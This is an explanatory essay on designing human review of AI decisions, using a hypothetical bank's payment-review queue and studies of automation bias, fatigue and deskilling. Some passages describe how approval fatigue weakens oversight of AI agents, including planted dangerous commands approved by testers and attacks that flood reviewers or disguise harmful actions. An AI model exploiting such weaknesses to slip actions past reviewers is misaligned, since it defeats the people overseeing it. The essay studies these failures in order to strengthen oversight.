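When the proposed mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.6 points from the fair mark if they thought an AI had proposed it, and 1.4 points if they thought a colleague had. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the researchers estimated that the distance from the fair mark was 22% larger under the AI label. When the proposed mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The researchers attribute the larger error with harsh marks mainly to teachers believing that the strict AI was competent, but this explanation is doubtful because teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and lenient cases.

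The label had a smaller effect than the proposed mark. Every teacher could have calculated the fair mark from the list, yet roughly half of the three-point error remained, whoever was said to have made it. Some teachers may have had their own reasons for a different mark, and their only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. Still, reviewers may not check a proposed mark even when checking is easy.

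### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If the AI's answer influences reviewers, an obvious response is to hide it until they have made their own decision. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, using simulated AI advice that became less accurate over time. In the study, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they thought was an AI with 96% accuracy. The researchers had actually chosen the answers, making the advice right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that something had gone wrong.

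Half of the participants saw the advice before classifying a sound. The other half classified it first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. Everyone could replay the recordings as often as they liked.

Overall accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, where all the AI's advice was wrong. The researchers expected participants who answered before seeing the advice to resist bad advice better, but in the last block they scored 52% and the other group 65%. The judge-first group's initial answers didn't get less accurate as the AI did, so these participants could still hear the difference. After seeing the advice, they changed right answers to wrong ones to agree with it.

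Each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, so the 13-point difference in the last block could be due to chance. Judging first could have been anywhere from two points better to 27 points worse. The study therefore doesn't support judging first in this task, but it doesn't show that it does harm.

Participants' confidence in their own answers had dropped by the third block, but their trust in the AI did not drop significantly until the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians who disagreed with a supposedly 96% accurate system doubted themselves first. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, while 18 said they had noticed changes when the researchers asked directly.

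By the removal test used for the bank's queue, these participants were still useful in the last block, because they got 58% of cases right and the AI alone would have got every case wrong. But random guessing would have got about 50% right, since there were two possible answers and half of the sounds were abnormal. In the first block the participants did harm, because they were right 81% of the time with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 90% of the time.

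The laboratory experiment simulated an unusually fast collapse and always presented the blocks in the same order. Participants knew the patient's age group and sex and where on the body the recording was made, but had no vital signs or other clinical information. They rated their own skill at the task as average. A cardiologist with a patient in the room might do much better.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes another experiment in which participants judged first. Each of 46 dermatology physicians answered 16 questions alone, then saw answers from CORA, a language-model system that cites its sources, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

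They also judged whether the sources supported CORA's answer, which made a large difference when they and CORA disagreed:

| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: physician switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

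These physicians checked the sources, and the sources misled them. The second row contains only 48 decisions. Nobody assigned convincing sources at random, either, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may also have been the hardest to recognise. But a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues found a similar result. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice didn't remove the effect. If the bank's AI explained its decisions by pointing to similar past payments, reviewers might find its correct decisions easier to accept and its wrong ones harder to catch.

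### Why a better AI leaves errors that are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for a target, the volunteers missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and in drivers looking for road hazards.

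Older vigilance research also found that people overlook rare events, but those events were brief signals that people could easily miss by looking away. In screening, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, the image stays in front of the expert until she chooses to move on. A payment record does too, so the bank's reviewers can miss an error they had time to find.

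Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. One explanation is that people who almost never find a target come to expect that the next odd shape is nothing either, so they need more evidence before they say they have found something. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) use this idea, called a shift in criterion, in their meta-analysis, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. It implies that a reviewer sees the warning sign but dismisses it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, put more weight on attention, which means the reviewer may never take in the sign at all. They ran an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials.

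The effect is also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including responding more slowly and searching in pairs. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also caused more false alarms.

Reviewers are looking for wrong AI decisions, which are rare and become rarer as the AI improves. In a trial of AI-assisted lung pathology, the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or about one in 44, according to *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The remaining errors may also be subtler, since conspicuous errors are the easiest for developers to find and fix.

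At the bank, 84 of the 480 decisions referred each day are wrong, so each of the five reviewers gets about 17 wrong decisions a day. Suppose a new AI makes only 12 errors a day instead of 120, and the bank still refers 480 decisions, including 70% of the errors. Each reviewer now gets fewer than two wrong decisions a day. If their detection rate drops from 60% to 30% as a result, the share of errors they stop falls from 38% to 19%.

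The bank's customers are still much better off, because fewer than ten errors a day get through instead of 75, but that improvement comes from the AI. The claim that reviewers stop at least 30% of the AI's errors is now false, although nobody has changed the staffing, training or referral rule.

The size of the fall is a guess, because most of this research uses images, whereas the bank's reviewers read records. A test that fills the queue with known errors could hide the problem, because it would make errors common during the test.

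### The three-hundredth request

A reviewer who meets plenty of errors can still stop reading if most requests look the same, a problem known in hospitals as alert fatigue. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied software reminders to primary-care clinicians. Clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But they showed no sign of tiring of a newly introduced alert over time, which suggests that uninformative repetition was a larger problem than familiarity.

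People who supervise AI agents face a similar stream of requests. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users who have to keep approving an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them. Tired users approve the action, just as tired clinicians dismiss the alert, because that lets them carry on working. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which experienced programmers took shortcuts, treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests.

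The published figures for Claude Code, a 97% approval rate and a 13.6% detection rate for planted dangerous commands, are consistent with approval fatigue. They don't show that fatigue was the cause, because dangerous commands were also rare and some testers may not have understood them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both make agents, have named approval fatigue as a core weakness of this kind of oversight.

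Referring more cases can make a system less safe if reviewers tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a filter that asks a person to approve five actions with one that asks about hundreds. The second appears to provide more oversight, but its reviewer is approving everything by the three-hundredth request.

Referring more actions to a reviewer can reduce the number of dangerous ones she stops, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agent attempts four dangerous actions in a day. A selective filter refers 20 actions, including three of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer recognises 80% of those three, so she stops 2.4 on average. A cautious filter refers 300 actions, including all four dangerous ones, but she recognises only 30% of the four, so she stops 1.2 on average. The cautious filter would be better only if she could recognise more than 60% of the dangerous actions among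 the 300.

An attacker can deliberately exploit reviewers' tendency to miss errors. The Singapore Consensus describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. A fraudster could try to tire the bank's reviewers by sending dozens of unusual but legitimate payments before a fraudulent one.

### Speeding up under load

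In *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety*, Diwas KC and Christian Terwiesch (2009) used hospital records to show that staff worked faster when they were busier. When the workload of staff who move patients around the hospital rose by 20%, each trip took about 30 seconds less. Heart and chest surgery patients also went home sooner when the unit was busier. Long periods of overwork slowed the staff down again. The formulas used to staff a queue usually leave out both effects, because they assume that a review takes as long on a busy day as on a quiet one. In surgery, a 10% increase in overwork was associated with a 2% increase in the likelihood that a patient would die. Sicker patients or other differences between periods could explain part of these associations.

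Faster reviews can help a queue with a deadline. On the staffing formula's assumptions, the bank's five reviewers decide about 80% of cases within ten minutes when a review averages four minutes. If they cut the average to three minutes, they decide about 96% in time. Whether customers benefit depends on what happens to detection:

| Average review | Decided in time | Detection rate | Share of AI errors stopped |
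|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 80% | 60% | 34% |
| 3 minutes | 96% | 60% | 40% |
| 3 minutes | 96% | 50% | 34% |
| 3 minutes | 96% | 40% | 27% |

The faster reviewers do better as long as they still recognise more than half of the errors they see. If they recognised only 40%, the bank would break its 30% promise even as its figures for waiting times and missed deadlines improved.

Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey tested how time pressure affects people working with and without an automated aid in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2022). Participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect a luggage X-ray. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before the inspection, and participants did worse with less time whether or not they had the aid. In the other, the advice came after the inspection, and less time hurt only the participants without the aid. In both experiments,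 participants with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

Those results don't transfer directly to payment reviews, which take minutes rather than seconds. But the medical experiments were less rushed. The physicians in Pakistan had over 12 minutes per case, and participants in Schlicker and colleagues' study could replay each sound at will. Schlicker and colleagues expect fatigue, competing demands and time pressure to make oversight harder in real clinics.

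### Reviewers who reject right answers

People also ignore good advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave one group of physicians access to GPT-4 and another only conventional resources. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, as *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI advice did improve diagnosis, whether it came before or after the physician's own opinion, but *AI Consilium* notes that the physicians with AI again did not outperform the AI alone.

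Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. If a bank's AI is right 99% of the time, it is probably better than the reviewers, unless the referral rule selects cases in which people have an advantage.

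The same reviewers can trust wrong outputs and distrust correct ones. With one reasoning model, physicians trusted 67 incorrect outputs and distrusted 37 correct ones, according to *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026). Telling reviewers to be more sceptical might lead them to trust fewer incorrect outputs but distrust more correct ones. If the bank's reviewers wrongly changed 10% of the right decisions they see instead of 3%, they would add about 38 errors a day, cancelling most of the benefit of the 45 they correct.

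In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, people mostly ignored an AI's advice but still picked up its bias. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Participants chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. One group worked alone, a second had advice from a "fair" AI that didn't use gender or nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

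Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so the warning made no visible difference. They followed neither closely. Even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's policy design unit, said they "largely ignored AI advice", and Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

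The advice still shifted the overall results. Participants working alone favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. The AI's bias affected who got the job or the loan even though participants disagreed with the AI on roughly half of all cases, a rate that a bank might take as a sign that its reviewers were thinking independently.

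### Where reviewers do catch the machine's mistakes

The best-known counterexample comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova examined the records and found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the system.

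The hotline staff had heard the caller's account and could look at the family's records, so they had information that the score didn't fully capture. Schlicker and colleagues' participants had only a recording, a picture and a few facts about the patient. The bank's reviewers have similarly limited information unless they ring the customer.

People also defer more to an AI as its output gets harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and junior staff and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong output. Goulas and colleagues' study of teachers shows that easy verification isn't enough, but a reviewer still has a better chance of catching an error in a payment to a builder with an invoice attached than in a transfer between relatives with no documents.

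Reviewers also need to feel safe disagreeing with the system. The EDPS warns that operators may avoid overriding a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. They also complained that they rarely got feedback on whether decisions had been right. The bank's reviewers, too, rarely learn whether they were right to refuse a payment.

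## Designing the reviewer's task, time and authority

The imaginary bank can't make its AI's errors obvious, but it decides what its reviewers look at, how long they have, what they can stop and what their managers blame them for. For most of these choices, researchers have better evidence about the problem than about the remedy. The bank should therefore decide in advance how it will tell whether a remedy has failed.

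### Evidence the AI didn't write

A reviewer who reads only the AI's summary of a payment can tell whether the summary makes sense, but she needs evidence from another source to check whether it is true. For the man sending £6,000 to a new account, her screen could open with the payee's details and the man's past payments and phone number, with the AI's reasoning on a second tab.

Operators often add an explanation of the AI's answer instead, which can make reviewers' decisions worse. The EDPS's 2025 paper on oversight describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. They chose the right treatment less often when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. By contrast, *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance,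 but only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

An explanation can be easy to read but hard to check. "This looks like normal household spending" gives the reviewer nothing to look up. If the explanation is instead "The customer has paid this account six times since March", she can check it against the payment history in seconds. Checking still won't catch every error, because a true fact can support a wrong decision. In the dermatology experiment described earlier, physicians mostly gave up right answers when a source seemed to back the AI.

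The bank can test its explanations by showing them on a random half of cases, including seeded errors. If reviewers agree with the AI more often when they see an explanation, whether the AI is right or wrong, the explanations are increasing agreement without helping reviewers detect errors.

### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) reported the best-known experiment in *To Trust or to Think*. They analysed the answers of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

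Some participants had no AI, while others saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Depending on their group, participants in the forcing conditions had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, had to click a button to see it, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

| Picked the right ingredient | No AI | AI's suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
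| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that when it was right, people in the forcing groups answered correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for those who saw its suggestion at once. At the bank, that would mean reviewers catch more errors but also make more false overrides. The main comparison also pools the three forcing designs, so we can't tell from it how much answering first contributed.

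Later results conflict. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that even physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first, especially if it came with a language model's explanation. But in Schlicker and colleagues' heart-sound experiment, judging before seeing the AI's recommendation brought no gain. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the AI's influence.

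Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. The starchy ingredient was visible in the photograph, so people who looked properly could be fairly sure of it. The physicians had a harder judgement to make, and the researchers had told them the AI was 96% accurate. Judging a borderline payment is probably more like judging a heart sound than identifying food in a photograph, so the bank shouldn't count on forcing to raise its detection rate.

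Recording a reviewer's first answer is still useful as a measurement. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it leaves an audit trail, which the bank could use to find cases where a reviewer changed a correct answer after seeing the AI's. If this happens often, the technique has failed as a remedy.

Recording a first answer also takes time, and users may dislike it. If it added 30 seconds to every review, the average wait for one of the bank's five reviewers would roughly triple, from 2.2 minutes to about seven. Asking for a first answer on a random tenth of cases would give the bank most of the information and would add about 24 minutes of work a day across the team.

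### Minutes per case and cases per shift

A minimum review time is meant to stop reviewers from approving cases unread. The bank could keep the "agree" button inactive for the first minute. Under the staffing formula's assumptions, this would raise the average review time only from 4 minutes to 4.1. A two-minute minimum would raise it to 4.4 and keep the five reviewers busy 89% of the time.

A single minimum review time won't suit every case. The EDPS notes that confirming that a picture shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is breaking the law. A timer also can't ensure that reviewers read the case. If they start agreeing one second after the button becomes active, they are waiting for the timer, and the bank should instead require them to open the payee's history before they can agree.

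A cap on cases per shift addresses fatigue. Tired reviewers agree too readily, and they may also stop using tools that take an extra step. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, reports a trial in which emergency doctors consulted an AI less as their shifts went on. Tired reviewers at the bank would probably skip the phone call to the customer first, even though it is their best source of new information.

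Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and sharing long oversight jobs among several people, but they don't give a safe number of cases. The bank has to find its own by comparing detection and phone calls in the first and last hours of a shift.

### Stopping a payment and stopping the AI

A reviewer who can only release or refuse a payment has to guess when information is missing. A third option, holding the payment for an hour without a manager's permission, would give her time to reach the customer. The bank should count how often managers reverse reviewers' decisions and how often reviewers ask for permission they don't need. A high count of either would suggest that reviewers have little authority in practice.

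Judges have more authority to ignore an algorithm than most reviewers do. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, finds no evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores, and finds that the scores have at most a very modest effect on their decisions. Authority might be part of the reason, but judges also hear the parties and their lawyers, so comparing them with other reviewers can't separate the effect of authority from that of information. The review also calls for longer studies of how overrides change over time.

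When the whole system is failing, somebody needs the power to halt it as well as to override single cases. In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual standardised students' grades with an algorithm, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Whoever can halt a system also needs a way to notice that it is failing. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment missed the AI's collapse, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual physicians to detect such failures.

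Suppose a software fault makes the bank's AI refuse salary payments from one large employer. The team might see 15 of these refusals in an hour, but each reviewer would see only three and could correct them without suspecting a pattern. The bank therefore needs someone to watch the team's total overrides. At the bank's assumed error rates, the team makes about eight overrides an hour. Chance alone would produce an hour with 20 or more only about once in 700 working days, so 20 would be a sensible threshold for stopping to investigate.

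The AI handles 1,500 payments an hour, so a reviewer may hesitate to stop all of them on a suspicion. She would be more likely to use a smaller switch that suspends the AI's decisions on one kind of payment, such as salaries. The bank should also run drills in which reviewers press the halt button. If nobody has pressed it before, it may not work, or reviewers may not believe they are allowed to use it.

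### Forms that make agreement easier

The UK Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend migrants for immigration decisions or enforcement. Campaigners obtained some documents about it after a year of freedom-of-information requests. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one. They also have more time to change a rejection to an acceptance than to change an acceptance to a rejection.

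The Home Office told the ICO that staff consider every recommendation and have no targets for accepting or rejecting them. In a statement published by Privacy International, lawyers for some of the migrants said officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons. The documents show that officials have an incentive to agree, but nobody can tell how strong it is without acceptance rates for a different form for comparison.

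The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

The bank should ask why a reviewer overruled its AI, because her answer can help improve the AI or the referral rule. To make agreeing and disagreeing take the same effort, it could have her select the piece of evidence that decided each case, whether or not she agrees with the AI. At ten seconds a case, this would take the team 80 minutes a day. Where the bank wants extra friction, it should add it to the action that is harder to undo, such as releasing a very large payment, rather than to disagreement with the AI. If everyone starts choosing the first item on the list, the form is no longer collecting real reasons.

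### Targets and blame

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and issued debt notices automatically. Employees were supposed to check the notices, but the EDPS says many processed them without proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. These employees had the formal power to stop a wrong notice, but doing so made them look less productive.

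Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and keeping oversight away from anyone who benefits from approvals. At the bank, reviewers shouldn't report to the team that earns fees from completed payments. Managers still need to know how long reviews take, but they can measure this across the whole queue and leave it out of individual appraisals.

The risk of blame can also push reviewers to agree with the AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a study in which mock jurors considered radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When an AI had flagged the problem and the radiologist had disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case, more than when the AI had also missed it. Fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist after learning how often the AI was wrong.

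The jurors' reaction makes some sense, because the AI was right in both cases. But a radiologist has to decide before she knows whether the AI is right, and agreeing with it may look safer. The researchers worry that this will lead to unnecessary scans.

The bank can reduce the pressure by investigating mistakes the same way whether the reviewer agreed with the AI or overruled it, and by including the AI's error rate for that kind of payment in the file. Assessing reviewers on seeded errors is fairer than assessing them on the cases where customers happen to complain. However, Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that people learn to meet whatever measure their managers use. One warning sign would be a fall in overrides across the team after a manager disciplines someone for a wrong one.

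### When a second reviewer helps

Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of wrong decisions and changes 3% of right ones, and that two reviewers' mistakes are independent. The result depends on what the bank does when they disagree:

| Who can change the AI's decision | Wrong decisions caught | Right decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 3% |
| Either of two reviewers | 84% | 5.9% |
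| Two reviewers, only if both agree | 36% | 0.1% |

A bank that added a second signature to every override, as a precaution, would therefore catch fewer errors than with one reviewer.

It is also hard to keep two reviewers' judgments independent. In the mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews, a wrong suggestion reduced experts' accuracy from 82% to 46%. If their mistakes were otherwise independent, two experts would both be wrong about 3% of the time without the suggestion and about 29% of the time with it. The EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person checks the first one's decision, from parallel review, in which neither knows the other's answer. Parallel review removes the first reviewer's influence, but both reviewers can still follow the AI unless the bank hides the AI's answer from at least one of them.

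Having a second reader check every payment that the first lets through would add about 418 readings a day at the bank, or 28 hours of work. Second readers would find about 20 more errors if their mistakes were independent of the first readers', but only three if they caught one in ten of the errors the first readers missed. The second reading would also have to fit into the same ten minutes.

The bank should therefore use second readers only for a few payments that it could never recover. Two such payments an hour would add about 64 minutes of work a day. If the second reader rarely catches a seeded error that the first one missed, the bank would do better to use her time for phone calls.

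### Keeping the skill to disagree

Reviewers who always work with an AI may lose the ability to work without it. The study researchers discuss most often comes from Poland, where doctors used AI that marks possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. It measured the share of procedures in which a doctor found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

According to eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers*, the 19 doctors worked at four centres and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the centres introduced the AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 procedures, or 28.4%. Sánchez reports that afterwards, in procedures without the AI, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. A six-point drop is unlikely to be chance, but the study compared different patients at different times, without random assignment.

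The study's results need to be read with caution because, even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of procedures, a lower rate than before they had any AI. In randomised trials, AI has increased detection, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one of them. The patients or the working conditions in the study may therefore have changed as well as the doctors' skill.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI in colonoscopies. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, and counted the procedures in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3% of procedures before they used the AI and 27.2% after they stopped.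 The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI and had a rate of 36.3% afterwards, but no significant gain remained after adjustment for patient differences.

This doesn't rule out the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall of about five percentage points or a rise of two. The AI hadn't helped them, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. Three of the less experienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

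Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. Neither colonoscopy study tested whether this preserves skill, but it is a precaution that adds little work because the cases need a decision anyway. If each reviewer decided four payments a day without ever seeing the AI's answer, the bank could also compare aided and unaided work. A falling detection rate on the unaided cases would be a sign of lost skill, unless the cases had become harder.

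Reviewers also need to learn how their cases turned out. This feedback may not be enough if they have already seen the AI's suggestion. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts the AI's suggestion. Cases that reviewers decide without seeing a suggestion give them some feedback on their own judgement.

### A reviewer's post at the bank

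Four measures would together add nearly four hours of work a day: first answers on a tenth of cases, a one-minute minimum review time, a reason for every decision, and a second reader for two payments an hour. With this added work, five reviewers would be busy 89% of the time and six would be busy 74% of the time. The bank therefore assigns six reviewers to the queue and changes its safety claim to match.

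| Part of the post | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find and correct wrong AI payment decisions before they take effect |
| Evidence | Opens the payment history and payee details before the AI's reasoning, and can ring any customer |
| Order | Records her own answer first on a random tenth of cases |
| Time | Can't agree with the AI in the first minute, and has no personal speed target |
| Workload | Seven reviewers share six places, so each spends just over an hour of an eight-hour day away from the queue for breaks and feedback. Each handles about 70 cases a day and no more than 85 |
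| Power over a payment | Can release it, refuse it or hold it for an hour without permission |
| Power over the AI | Can suspend its decisions on one kind of payment. The duty manager can suspend them all, and must investigate if the team makes 20 overrides in an hour |
| Forms | Selects the deciding piece of evidence, whether she agrees or overrules |
| Second reviewer | For the two largest irreversible payments an hour, a colleague decides separately without seeing her answer or the AI's, and either can stop the payment |
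| Skill | Decides four payments a day without the AI's answer, and learns each week how her investigated cases turned out |
| Assessment | Managers use seeded errors and correct decisions, not complaints or speed. They investigate wrong agreements and wrong overrides in the same way |
| Reporting line | Reports to the head of fraud risk, who has no revenue target |

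## Deciding what happens when cases outnumber reviewers

A bank that staffs its queue well for an ordinary day can still get more cases than its reviewers can handle, for instance when a new scam makes hundreds of payments look borderline at once. It has to decide beforehand what will happen to the payments nobody has time to review.

In the simplest example, the original five reviewers take four minutes a case and can together finish 75 an hour. Arrivals rise from the usual 60 cases an hour to 120 for two hours. The six reviewers in the redesigned post would do only slightly better, at about 81 cases an hour, because they have extra tasks.

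### Two hours at double volume

If every case waits its turn, the line grows by 45 cases an hour. A new case waits for the team to clear everything ahead of it, at 75 an hour. Ignoring random variation, the day looks like this:

| Time since the surge began | Cases waiting | Wait for a new case |
|---|---|---|
| 17 minutes | 13 | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 45 | 36 minutes |
| 2 hours (surge ends) | 90 | 72 minutes |
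| 4 hours | 60 | 48 minutes |
| 6 hours | 30 | 24 minutes |
| 8 hours | 0 | none |

New cases start to miss the ten-minute deadline after about 17 minutes. Once the surge ends, the backlog takes six hours to clear, because the team can handle only 15 extra cases an hour at normal volume. Of the 600 cases that arrive over the eight hours, about 520 wait longer than ten minutes, and most of those arrive after the surge.

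The bank lets the AI's decision take effect after ten minutes. If software removes expired cases, the queue stays short, but about three in eight new cases expire before anyone opens them.

The other five in eight do badly too. When reviewers take the oldest case first in an overloaded queue, nearly every case they open is about to expire. They spend four minutes on a payment that goes out after one. The bank could tell them to take the newest case first, or it could stop the clock when a reviewer opens a case. On the staffing formula's assumptions, and with the same referral and detection rates as before, the results in a long surge would be:

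| Rule | Cases decided in time | Share of AI errors stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest first, clock keeps running | 16% | 7% |
| Newest first, clock keeps running | 54% | 23% |
| Oldest first, clock stops when a reviewer opens the case | 63% | 26% |
| *Normal volume, for comparison* | *80%* | *34%* |

Stopping the clock has almost no downside, since it delays a payment only while someone is looking at it. But none of these rules reaches the 30% in the bank's claim.

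### Choosing a default

The bank has six ways to deal with the excess, and it can combine them.

| Option | What it achieves | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the payment until someone reviews it | Reviewers see every case | Customers wait up to 72 minutes |
| Refuse it | Stops any fraud among the unreviewed payments | Also refuses honest customers |
| Let the AI's decision stand | Nobody waits long | The AI's errors take effect |
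| Slow or stop the AI's intake | Stops the line from growing | Also delays payments the AI would have settled correctly |
| Call in reserves | Keeps review going for more cases | They may come too late |
| Refer only the gravest cases | Saves reviewers' time for the largest losses | The AI decides the rest alone |

Three extra reviewers would raise capacity to 120 cases an hour, which would stop the queue from growing but not shorten it. If they took half an hour to arrive, 22 cases would already be waiting, which a team of ten could clear in 45 minutes. Reserves therefore have to be trained people who can leave other work within a few minutes. They can't be the staff who handle fraud calls, because a scam would keep both teams busy.

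Slowing the intake works best if the bank knows where the extra cases come from. If a faulty update has lowered the AI's confidence on salary payments, the bank can suspend the AI's decisions on those payments and leave everything else running. Slowing all payments equally would mean delaying about three-eighths of them to get referrals back to 75 an hour.

When no reviewer is available, the bank can hold a payment, refuse it or let the AI's decision stand, and it doesn't need the same default for every payment. Refusals are usually reversible, so the AI's refusals can stand, but if the AI decides to release £6,000 to a new account, the bank should hold the payment. Holding a payment can still do harm, for example if a family loses a house because the deposit arrived late, so the bank should give customers at risk of such harm a number to ring.

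Letting the AI's decision stand keeps the service running and produces no visible backlog, but it removes the safeguard just when the bank is likely to need it. Surges may come when the AI is least accurate, in which case errors and missed reviews rise together. A fraudster who knew the rule could also cause a surge by sending hundreds of borderline payments and hiding the valuable ones among them.

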